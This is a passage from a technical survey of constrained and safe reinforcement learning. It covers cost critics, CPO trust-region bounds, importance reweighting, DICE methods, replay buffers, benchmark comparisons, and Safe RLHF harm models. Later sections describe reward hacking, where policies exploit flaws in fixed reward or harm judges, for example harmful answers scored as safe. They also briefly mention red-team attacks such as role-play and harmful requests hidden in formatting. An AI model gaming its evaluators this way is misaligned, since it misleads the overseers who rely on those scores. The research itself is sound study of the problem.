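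A version of USC without refinement had a higher cost than the full method on all six tasks. On the four car tasks, it also had a higher cost than the conservative critic, but its reward was the same or higher. So the uncertainty weighting alone seems to have recovered some of the lost reward, while the low costs depended on the refinement.

### Cases where pessimism raised the cost or stopped learning

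Extreme pessimism in a critic can have the same effect as no pessimism. If the critic puts both of the robot's routes at the cap of 1, both get the same penalty, $\lambda$, and the robot takes the short cut for its higher reward. Updating $\lambda$ from measured cost does not help, because the penalties stay equal however large $\lambda$ becomes.

In Bethell and colleagues' comparison, the conservative critic had a clearly higher average cost than the plain critic on three tasks. On the harder button task, the plain critic's agent earned much less reward, so it may have caused less harm by doing less. With the conservative critic, the running robot's cost rose from 0.32 to 2.71, but its reward also rose. The robot arm is the clearest case, because the conservative critic led to both a higher cost and a lower reward. Results varied widely on all three tasks, and for the running robot the standard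 deviation was twice the average cost. The conservative critic had a lower average cost than the plain critic on only two of the six tasks, although Bethell and colleagues write that conservative critics lower costs further.

Tao and colleagues found similar results when they compared methods for fixed datasets. Over nine tasks, CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, had an average reward of 0.16, and VOCE, which trains conservative critics, averaged 0.13. Each exceeded the cost limit on four tasks. On one task, VOCE earned no reward and incurred 13 times the permitted cost. Imitating the safe trajectories in the data gave an average reward of 0.56 and exceeded the limit on two tasks. These methods differ in more than their pessimism, so the comparison does not establish that pessimism caused the poor results, but it shows that an agent can lose most of its reward and still be unsafe.

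Pessimism can also stop an agent from acting at all. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if $\alpha$ is much too large, no action will pass the filter, and the algorithm will keep drawing new actions forever. They prevent this by capping the draws at 100, but acknowledge that the cap also means the safety guarantee does not hold early in training, while the critic's estimates are still poor.

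## Using data from other policies: trust regions, reweighting and replay

An agent uses its cost critic to evaluate a policy that did not produce the critic's data. On-policy methods limit this mismatch to one update by gathering new data after each update. Methods that reuse old data have to correct for a larger mismatch or tolerate it.

### The worst case for a single update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derived a bound on the harm that one update can do. Let the cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ be the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as $\pi$ usually does there. The cost of a new policy $\pi'$ is then exactly

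$$J_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ describes how often the new policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The agent cannot know these frequencies before it runs the new policy, so CPO substitutes those of the old one. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions. The estimated cost must be within the limit, and the policy must stay inside a trust region, which means that its action probabilities may differ from the old ones by at most $\delta$ on average. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies.

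Because of the substitution, the new policy can exceed the cost limit by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the maximum, over all states, of the absolute value of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 140. A failure probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at these values.

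The divisor $(1-\gamma)^2$ accounts for most of this figure. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead. A change in behaviour can add cost at each of those steps and can also alter which states the agent reaches afterwards. Each effect contributes a factor of 100, which together makes 10,000. If $\varepsilon$ stayed at 0.1, lowering the bound to 0.01 would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-11}$, and the policy could then change only about five action choices in a million. In practice $\varepsilon$ tends to shrink with the step, so the requirement is less extreme but still severe. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that enforces the guarantee exactly, but they used the trust region instead because the exact update's steps would be too small to be useful.

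### Why small steps still help

The bound covers the worst possible shift in the states the agent visits, but the error is usually much smaller. Suppose the delivery robot can also choose how to climb the ramp on its short cut: fast, with a fall probability of 0.09, or slowly, with a probability of 0.01. It currently takes the short cut on 10% of trips and climbs fast on half of those, so a short-cut trip has the usual risk of 0.05 and the average cost over all trips is 0.0059. An update makes it take the short cut on 15% of trips and climb fast on 70% of those.

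CPO's estimate adds up the effects of the two changes, each calculated as if the other had not happened. This gives 0.00995, just within the limit of 0.01. The true cost is 0.01075, because the robot now also climbs fast on the additional trips over the ramp. The estimate leaves out the product of the two changes, $0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.0008$. If both changes had been half as large, the error would have been a quarter of that. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this holds generally because such an estimate has the same value and slope as the true quantity at the current policy, so only the curvature is missing.

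New data also stop the errors from adding up. Before each update, CPO measures the current policy's cost from new episodes, so the next update starts from the right cost even if the last one overshot. At $\delta = 0.01$, a robot that takes the short cut on half its trips can get down to about 43% in one update. It needs about five updates to reach its best policy, which takes the short cut on 18% of trips, and it can check its cost after each one.

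When the policy is a neural network, CPO solves the problem approximately, using linear approximations of reward and cost. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO's cost went almost directly to the limit in every experiment and stayed near it, while a standard multiplier method often overshot or undershot the limit. Starting that method with a multiplier of 1,000 kept it safe but could greatly reduce its reward. In most of these experiments, they also gave CPO a safety margin by adding to each step's cost the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as predicted by a model that they retrained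 at every iteration. Without this margin, CPO still came close to satisfying the constraint.

The bound assumes the cost advantages are exact, so it does not account for errors in the critic. A trust region does not remove these errors, since Gao and colleagues found their consistent underestimates in CPO, which uses one.

### Reweighting old actions

Importance weighting adjusts old data so that their average matches what the new policy would produce. Each recorded action receives the weight

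$$w = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data and $\pi$ is the policy under evaluation. Suppose the robot made 200 trips while it took the short cut half of the time, and it now takes it on 18% of trips. Each old short-cut trip gets a weight of 0.37 and each corridor trip a weight of 1.63. The old record contains about five falls on the short cut, which now count as 1.8. With the corridor's small contribution, the estimated cost is 0.01 per trip, the correct figure for the new policy. The unweighted record would give 0.0255.

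Reweighting works well when the new policy is safer than the old one, and old data can then be even better than new. The riskier policy fell more often, so its 200 trips determine the safer policy's cost as precisely as about 430 trips by the safer policy would. Reweighting works badly when the new policy is riskier. If the robot took the short cut on 1% of its old trips and now wants to take it on 50%, each old short-cut trip has a weight of 50. There is a 90% chance that 200 old trips contain no fall on the short cut, and the estimate is then far too low. A single such fall would push the estimate to 0.25, ten times the true value. The 200 old trips give an estimate about as precise as four new trips would.

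Weights cause more trouble over a whole episode because the ratios for each step multiply. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of more than a million. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new policy always takes the first. About one old episode in a million matches the new policy at every step and gets this weight, and all the others get a weight of zero. The estimate is correct on average but useless at any realistic sample size.

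CPO avoids the product by using only one ratio for each recorded state, as the version of its constraint in *TRC* (2023) shows explicitly. This corrects for the choice of action in each state but not for how often each state is visited, and the trust region has to keep the resulting error small.

### Clipped traces

A one-step bootstrapped target needs no reweighting, because it draws the next action from the current policy. The off-policy methods of Li and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues train their cost critics this way. Targets that add up several observed costs depend less on the critic's own estimates, but they require reweighting the recorded actions.

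Retrace and V-trace, two methods developed for reward, limit the weights in such targets by clipping the ratios. In Retrace, the weight on information from later steps is a product of terms of the form

$$\min\Bigl(1,\;\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\Bigr),$$

so it can never exceed 1. Clipping changes how far back the evidence travels, but in a table with enough data the estimates still converge to the values of the current policy. Where the two policies disagree, however, the product soon vanishes. Twenty steps with a ratio of one half leave a weight of one millionth, and the target is then nearly the same as a one-step target, with the same dependence on the critic.

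V-trace also clips the ratio that multiplies each step's correction, which changes the value the estimate converges to. With the clip at 1, it evaluates a compromise policy whose action probabilities are proportional to the smaller of $\pi$ and $\mu$. If a robot goes from taking the short cut on 18% of trips to 50%, or from 50% to 18%, the compromise policy takes it on 27% of trips and has a cost of 0.014. When the robot is becoming safer, this is a harmless overestimate of its new cost of 0.010. When it is becoming more dangerous and is about to break the constraint, the estimate is little more than half the true cost of 0.0255.

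*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) applied weighted multi-step targets to cost critics. The critics predict quantiles of the total cost, and each target combines predictions over one step, two steps and so on. The weight of a prediction shrinks by a fixed factor with each extra step and is multiplied by the product of the action ratios. The method does not clip the ratios, but it rescales the weights in each target to sum to one, so no target can grow without limit. A trust region also keeps successive policies close together.

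Kim, Lee and Oh report that one-step targets can bias the critic enough to make the policy too cautious or too risky, and that longer targets reduce this bias but add noise. On simulated navigation tasks, their full method had 1.78 times fewer constraint violations than the second-best method. Their method also limits a risk-averse measure of cost and has its own procedure for returning to safety, so this result does not show how much the weighted targets helped.

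### Correcting how often each state occurs

Another approach estimates the effect of the whole sequence with a single ratio. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency with which the policy visits a state and takes an action there, and $d^D(s,a)$ the frequency of the same pair in the data. The cost of the policy, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\bigr], \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

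This formula contains no product over steps. The learner has to find $w$ without running the policy, so it uses a balance condition. The frequency of each state must equal the frequency with which episodes start there plus the discounted frequency with which the policy arrives from other states. Methods that learn such ratios form the DICE (stationary distribution correction estimation) family. COptiDICE, a version for constrained problems, updates $\lambda$ from the reweighted cost.

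Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that a popular change to these methods invalidates the cost estimate. The earlier methods performed poorly in large, continuous problems, partly because the learned ratio could be zero for every action in a state, which leaves the policy undefined there. Later versions ignore part of the gradient during training, as ordinary bootstrapped critics do, and earn much more reward. However, Kim, Seo and colleagues proved that the resulting weights no longer satisfy the balance condition. The weights average to one over the recorded actions in each state, so they correct for how often the policy chooses each action but not for how often it visits each state.

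This error would be large for the robot. All falls happen on the ramp. If the robot has changed its behaviour only at the fork, where it chooses between the two routes, the recorded actions on the ramp keep a weight of 1. The estimated cost therefore stays at 0.0255 when the share of short cuts drops from 50% to 18%. If the share rises from 18% to 50%, the estimate stays at 0.01, and the robot appears to be exactly at its limit while it falls two and a half times as often as the limit allows.

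When Kim, Seo and colleagues added a cost constraint to the simplified method, it failed completely to satisfy the limit. Their method, CORSDICE, keeps the simplified training, then solves a second problem to find the missing ratio of state frequencies. It multiplies the two ratios and uses the product to update $\lambda$. They report more accurate cost estimates and the best performance to date on a standard benchmark for learning safely from fixed datasets.

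### What weights cannot recover

Reweighting multiplies each observed cost by a weight, so a cost that never occurred contributes zero whatever its weight. If the old policy never took the short cut, the ratio for that action is infinite and the data contain no cost to multiply by it. If the old policy took the short cut ten times without falling, which happens with a probability of 60%, the ratios are finite but the estimated risk of the short cut is zero. Clipping and distribution ratios only change how much each recorded event counts, so the estimate still omits any failure mode that no earlier policy encountered.

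Fixed datasets show the consequence most clearly, since the learner can never run its new policy to check. Guo and colleagues prove a bound for this case that resembles the one for CPO. The learned policy's cost can exceed that of the policy behind the data by at most

$$\frac{(c_{\max} + \gamma\,\varepsilon_b)\sqrt{2\delta_b}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, $\delta_b$ limits the KL divergence between the two policies, and $\varepsilon_b$ is a cost advantage similar to $\varepsilon$. With $c_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon_b = 0.1$, $\delta_b = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 1,550, although the discounted cost can never exceed 100.

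The reference point matters more than the size of the bound. CPO moves its trust region after every update, because it collects new data with each new policy. A learner with a fixed dataset has to stay close to the same policy throughout. With the same $\delta$ of 0.01, a robot whose data contain 50% short cuts could never reduce them below about 43%. Its cost would be at least 0.022, so it would always exceed the limit, whereas the online robot gets within the limit after about five updates. A wider region would let the offline robot become safer, but it would have to rely on the critic's estimates further from the data.

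Experiments on reward suggest that repeatedly using a critic without new data hurts performance. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) fitted a critic to the policy that had collected the data, then improved the policy only once, limiting how far it could move. On a large part of a standard benchmark, this simple method beat the published results of methods that alternate between evaluation and improvement. A cost critic has the same problem, and its errors are more dangerous because underestimating cost causes harm that no further data will reveal, whereas overestimating reward wastes effort.

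### What replay keeps and what it distorts

A replay buffer is a middle ground between fresh data and a fixed dataset. It preserves rare failures, especially if they are stored in a separate buffer, but most of its data comes from earlier versions of the policy.

Averaging over the buffer can therefore give a poor estimate of the cost being constrained. *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines algorithms that update $\lambda$ from the critic's average prediction over replayed steps. The cost limit applies to an episode from its start, but most states in the buffer come later. Suppose a policy incurs a total cost of 25, spread evenly over an episode. The cost still to come is 25 at the first step but only 12.5 on average over all steps. With undiscounted costs and a limit of 25, the algorithm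 would let the policy reach a total of 50 before it raised $\lambda$, even if every prediction were correct. In other tasks the average is too high, for example when the buffer contains many dangerous states that the current policy avoids.

Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a second buffer that contains only the first state of each episode, and update $\lambda$ from the critic's predictions for those states. The age of the data also stops being a problem, because starting states don't depend on the policy and old ones are as representative as new ones. Without the second buffer, their agent's cost was far below the limit on a walking task and far above it on a swimming task.

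The critic's predictions can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained SAC agents on a hopping task with a speed limit, holding $\lambda$ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. In their plots, the critic overestimates cost at $\lambda = 0$ and underestimates it at the larger values. Missing data alone probably wouldn't reverse the sign of the error, so the result supports the explanation based on minimisation. The overestimate at zero may come from correlated errors in reward and cost.

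To correct this, they train many cost critics and vary which of them enter the target. They raise the target by leaving out the lowest estimates and lower it by leaving out the highest. To choose which to leave out, the algorithm runs test episodes with the current policy and compares the predicted costs with the measured ones. It learns mostly from old data and uses a small amount of new data to keep the cost estimates from being too high or too low. When harm is rare, these test episodes have the same weakness as any measured cost, because most of them contain no failure.

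On nine tasks with five random seeds each, the two resulting algorithms usually earned more reward than five on-policy methods and mostly stayed at or below the cost limit. The largest difference was on a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle with a cost limit of 50. The SAC version had a reward of 3,636 and a cost of 48.3, compared with 763 and 46.0 for the best on-policy method. Averaging all the critics instead of adjusting the selection made learning much less steady.

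### On-policy and off-policy methods in benchmarks

Li and colleagues cite OmniSafe's benchmark as evidence that off-policy methods struggle to meet cost limits, but the published results support a weaker version of this claim. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* reports results after 1 million steps on most speed-limit tasks, and after 3 million on the humanoid and navigation tasks, where learning took longer. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results after 10 million steps. Both use a cost limit of 25. The table compares three methods on the eight tasks common to both.

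| Task | SAC-Lagrangian, 1 or 3 million steps: reward / cost | PPO-Lagrangian, 10 million steps: reward / cost | CPO, 10 million steps: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,897 / 5.7 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 3,099 / 14.1 |
| Cheetah, speed limit | 2,834 / 0.0 | 2,946 / 3.4 | 2,786 / 4.7 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 963 / 20.2 | 962 / 14.0 | 1,714 / 13.4 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,940 / 17.6 | 6,624 / 5.9 | 6,465 / 0.2 |
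| Swimmer, speed limit | 11 / 22.7 | 65 / 28.0 | 65 / 18.2 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,676 / 30.7 | 2,982 / 13.5 | 2,075 / 21.9 |
| Car to goal | 10.8 / 22.7 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 25.5 / 43.3 |
| Point robot to goal | 21.5 / 19.2 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 20.5 / 28.8 |

SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on one of the eight tasks, the fewest of the six constrained off-policy methods, while the two on-policy methods exceeded it on two each. Together, the six off-policy methods exceeded the limit in 17 of 48 cases, compared with 8 of 40 for the five on-policy methods that use a multiplier. Many of the averages have standard deviations as large as the averages themselves, so a difference of a few units on one task means little.

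OmniSafe's Lagrangian methods update $\lambda$ from measured cost, so the table tests only part of the loop. An algorithm that relied on the critic for this update could do much worse. Fresh data and small steps are not enough to keep cost within the limit. CPO met the limit on all six speed-limit tasks but exceeded it on all eight navigation tasks in the on-policy set, with costs between 28.8 and 48.9. Each update on the navigation tasks may start from a correct measurement of cost, but the critic still has to predict which movements will lead to a collision with a scattered hazard.

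Costs measured at the end of training also leave out the harm done during training. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, 10 million steps make 10,000 episodes, and an agent that stays exactly at a limit of 25 per episode accumulates a total cost of 250,000. An agent that needs only 1 million steps could average ten times the limit and cause no more harm in total. Kuznetsov makes this argument for off-policy methods in *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy* and supports it with a benchmark of six algorithms on 30 tasks. At the same level of performance, the off-policy algorithms had better safety results than the on-policy ones.

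In Li and colleagues' driving experiments, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier and SAC-Lagrangian each trained for 512,000 steps per scenario, with a single random seed. PPO caused 14,179 unsafe events in training, 2.7 times as many as SAC-Lagrangian, and collided 709 times in testing, 2.5 times as often. It would probably have improved with more training, but it would have had more collisions while it learned. An off-policy critic with some bias may therefore be safer overall than an on-policy critic that needs many more failures to learn the same thing, if each failure does real damage. The extra experience may be worthwhile when the damage happens mainly after training.

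## Harm models retrained on a language model's own outputs

A simulator records every collision, so its data can correct a critic that underestimates the risk. When a learned harm model supplies the cost signal, its underestimates are recorded as low costs, and nothing in the data corrects them. Suppose the harm model scores one kind of harmful answer as harmless, and 1 in 1,000 of the policy's answers is of this kind. A million answers then include about 1,000 of these, all with a low recorded cost. Only a person or a better judge who reads them can find the error. If people label a random sample of 5,000 answers, they will see about five of this kind, and the harm model can learn from those.

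The share of such answers may well grow during training, because the error lets an answer that helps with a harmful request earn a high reward without a penalty. If the share rises to 5%, the same sample will contain about 250. An error that the policy exploits heavily is therefore easy to find, but only if someone labels answers from the changed policy.

### Safe RLHF step by step

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a language model that followed instructions but often gave harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged the answers for harm and ranked them separately for helpfulness, because the more helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the more harmful one. Dai and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the helpfulness rankings.

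Suppose the crowdworkers ranked answer $y_h$ as more harmful than answer $y_l$. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, the harm model $C$ minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(s_h\,C(y_h)\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher score. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Rankings depend only on differences between scores, so without these two terms the zero point would be arbitrary and a cost limit would mean nothing. A version trained on rankings alone predicted the safety labels with an accuracy of only 55%.

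Ideally, every answer would score zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce and limited the average score instead, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third. The average can stay within the limit even when some answers are harmful. For example, if safe answers score −5 and unsafe ones +10, the average meets the limit of −3 with 13% unsafe answers.

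The policy trains with PPO on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$. The multiplier follows

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C - d),$$

where $\bar C$ is a running average of the harm model's scores for new answers, $d$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. This form keeps $\lambda$ positive, but a small $\lambda$ moves slowly. At the later rounds' learning rate of 0.04, an average score 2 above the limit takes about 110 updates to raise $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.

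Safe RLHF updates $\lambda$ much like the designs that use measured cost, but it gets the cost from the harm model. The delivery robot's $\lambda$ reached the right value even when the critic underestimated the cost, because the update used recorded falls. In Safe RLHF, an error in the harm model distorts both the policy and $\lambda$.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive $\lambda$.

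### Three rounds of new labels

After each of the first two rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. Some attacks asked the model to play a role, and others hid a harmful request among formatting instructions. The researchers also found refusals that contained harmful information. Red-team prompts made up about a tenth of those used in the second and third rounds. The model then gave three to six different answers to each prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and Dai and colleagues retrained the reward model, the harm model and the policy.

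| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs with two unsafe answers | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Labelled pairs with one unsafe answer | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| Harm model's accuracy in ranking pairs | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Harm model's accuracy in predicting safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

On a separate set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Judging by the harm scores, answers became clearly safer in the first round, and harmful answers declined further in the second. In the third round, answers became more helpful while most remained harmless. People also rated the final model much more helpful than the original.

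People judged the final answers, so the improvement cannot come only from the policy exploiting the harm model. It is unclear how much came from retraining the harm model, because Dai and colleagues did not run three rounds with the first harm model held fixed. The new prompts and the additional policy training could also have reduced harm.

The harm model's accuracy at predicting safety labels dropped by about ten percentage points after the first round. The remaining harmful answers may have been harder to recognise, though the figures are not strictly comparable because each round had its own test data. About 11.5% of the answers in the third round's pairs were unsafe. If the test data had the same mix, a model that called every answer safe would have been right 88.5% of the time, more often than the trained harm model.

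The table also shows that labelling became less efficient as the policy improved. By the third round, 83% of the pairs contained no unsafe answer, but crowdworkers still had to read them all. Each round took about two weeks of labelling and a week of quality control. Even then, the labels were noisy, because crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time.

### Successors and the fixed harm model

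Most successors to Safe RLHF change how the policy trains against the harm score or what the constraint requires. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images and still updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from a moving average of harm scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive $\lambda$ with a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates to both the policy and $\lambda$ so that they oscillate less.

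*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes three other methods. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the policy meets the limit. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of scores instead of the average. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on the labelled data. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against harm as the model generates text.

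HC-RLHF's high-confidence limit on harm scores can protect against an unlucky sample of answers, but not against errors in the harm model. If the harm model scores a dangerous kind of answer as harmless, a language model that gives such answers can still meet the limit.

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that repeated rounds use more resources than necessary. One round of supervised training on 30,000 examples, without any red-teaming, gave a harmlessness score comparable to that of Dai and colleagues' model. The result shows that old labels can be enough to score well on a fixed evaluation. It is weaker evidence that they will cover the answers of a policy that keeps changing.

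Dai and colleagues also trained a "unified" harm model on balanced data from all three rounds and used it to compare finished policies. Later researchers have used this model without retraining it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its scores as the cost signal for a small language model, and *BSO* (2026) uses it to measure the share of harmless answers.

The unified model predicted 85.8% of the safety labels correctly. If it errs equally often on safe and unsafe answers, it would flag about 16% of the answers of a policy whose true harm rate is 2.45%, and 14% of the answers of a perfectly safe one. It can therefore detect a large improvement but can barely distinguish two policies that are both mostly safe. If the policy has also been trained against it, a better score may only mean that the policy now produces harmful answers that the model mislabels as safe.

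### Over-optimising a fixed judge

Most controlled measurements of this kind of exploitation concern reward models. In the reference experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to avoid the expense of human labels. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then trained a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

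The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $x$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(x) = x\,(\alpha - \beta\ln x),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $x^* = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta x^*$. At $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, the policy is no better than before training.

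Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the gap to two main causes. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the apparent gain comes from selecting favourable noise, as in the minimisation bias. When the gold score and the noise have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real, and the gold score still rises. The gold score falls only if something else is wrong, such as a proxy that has learned a pattern that fails outside its training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, while very long ones are worse.

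More data and larger proxies reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the amount of data, and that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

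Gao, Schulman and Hilton also used their formula to predict what retraining would do. Suppose the policy covers the distance $x$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new proxy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Its total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{x}{k}\Bigl(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{x}{k}\Bigr) = x\,(\alpha - \beta\ln x + \beta\ln k).$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $\beta x\ln k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. It does not change the $\alpha$ term, which includes the loss from noise. The formula also puts the peak at $k$ times the distance and makes it $k$ times as high. These gains cannot grow indefinitely, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected the formula to break down when the rounds become too short.

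### Retraining the judge over four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining with a similar simulation. In each of four rounds, the latest policy produced two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy trained on the choices. The 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Nearly all configurations used eight random seeds.

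Retraining narrowed the gap between the proxy and gold scores. At a KL divergence above about 200, the first round's policies collapsed to negative gold scores, while those from later rounds stayed positive. The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every design. Even in the last round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again once the policy had changed a lot, which the average scores did not fully show.

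Pooling the data from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But the pooled set grew with each round, so the proxies were trained on more data as well as on older answers. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new data but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than with the latest data alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to have come from the amount of data. The first round had only 1,000 comparisons, so more data could improve the proxies considerably.

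The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice. In the runs that always continued from the latest policy, performance got worse again in the second round, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of earlier policies brought steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs. A better reward model therefore could not always repair a policy that had already over-optimised a worse one.

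These results do not directly test Gao, Schulman and Hilton's prediction, which assumes that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. That assumption fits policies that continue from the previous round's policy, and those policies did worst. Dai and colleagues also trained this way, but their policies did not collapse, possibly because the researchers used human judgements on a small test set to help compare several stopping points in each round.

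Wolf and colleagues relate their experiment to performative prediction because each reward model changes the answers that the next one trains on. As with the vetoing critic, a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, so retraining is not guaranteed to converge.

### What ensembles fix and what they leave

An ensemble could reveal errors without new labels if its members disagreed about them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied this in the same kind of simulation. Wolf and colleagues report that the promising results came from combining an ensemble with conservative optimisation, such as training the policy on the members' lowest score, and that averaging the scores helped little.

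*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models generalised better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final training stage. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model. Neither eliminated reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward, because all the members shared some errors.

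Harm models that share an error pose the same problem as cost critics that do, and adding more of them to an ensemble does not solve it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward. That is the right policy if the members' errors cancel on average, but if the members share a bias, a larger ensemble only fits the policy more precisely to the biased reward.

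*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) observed this on school mathematics problems with known answers. Training against several evaluators made the reward smoother than training against one, but the late collapse was the same. The ensemble's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the policy had apparently found strategies that worked on all the evaluators. The failure was visible because the problems had known answers, which most questions of harm lack.

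Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the models' scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one came close to the results of pooling all the data. The combined models had trained on answers from different policies, so their scores were more likely to differ than those of models trained on the same data. Each round also added new gold labels.

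### Training the policy and the judge together

Because each round of human labels takes weeks, several methods update the reward model during training without waiting for new labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between improving the policy with the reward model and using feedback from the policy updates to adapt the reward model to the new policy's answers. This keeps the reward model up to date with the policy, but if both models share a wrong preference, their updates provide no independent evidence against it.

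*Cooper* (2025) trains a reward model on examples drawn from the policy's own answers. For each question, the policy writes several answers and the reward model scores them. A fixed rule then selects an answer that matches a known solution, and a second language model turns it into a negative example. The reward model therefore gets a reliable correct example even when its own scores are wrong. *SPARK* (2025) trains a single model both to answer questions and to judge answers, so that each skill can improve the other, but the model may also have the same blind spots in both roles.

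No simple rule can decide whether an answer is harmful, so a joint method for harm needs something that can read the answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) uses a language model for this. At intervals during training, the language model checks the policy's answers for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to reward, and writes penalties for it. A judge then applies the penalties to every new answer.

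Baldo and colleagues tested the method on clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone kept raising its score, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Undesirable patterns spread to most answers, and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. With the penalties, training could run longer and gave better benchmark results. The penalties still helped after the reward model was retrained on the behaviours already discovered, so continued reading was still useful. The method can penalise only what the reading model flags as undesirable.

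### How far these results carry over to harm

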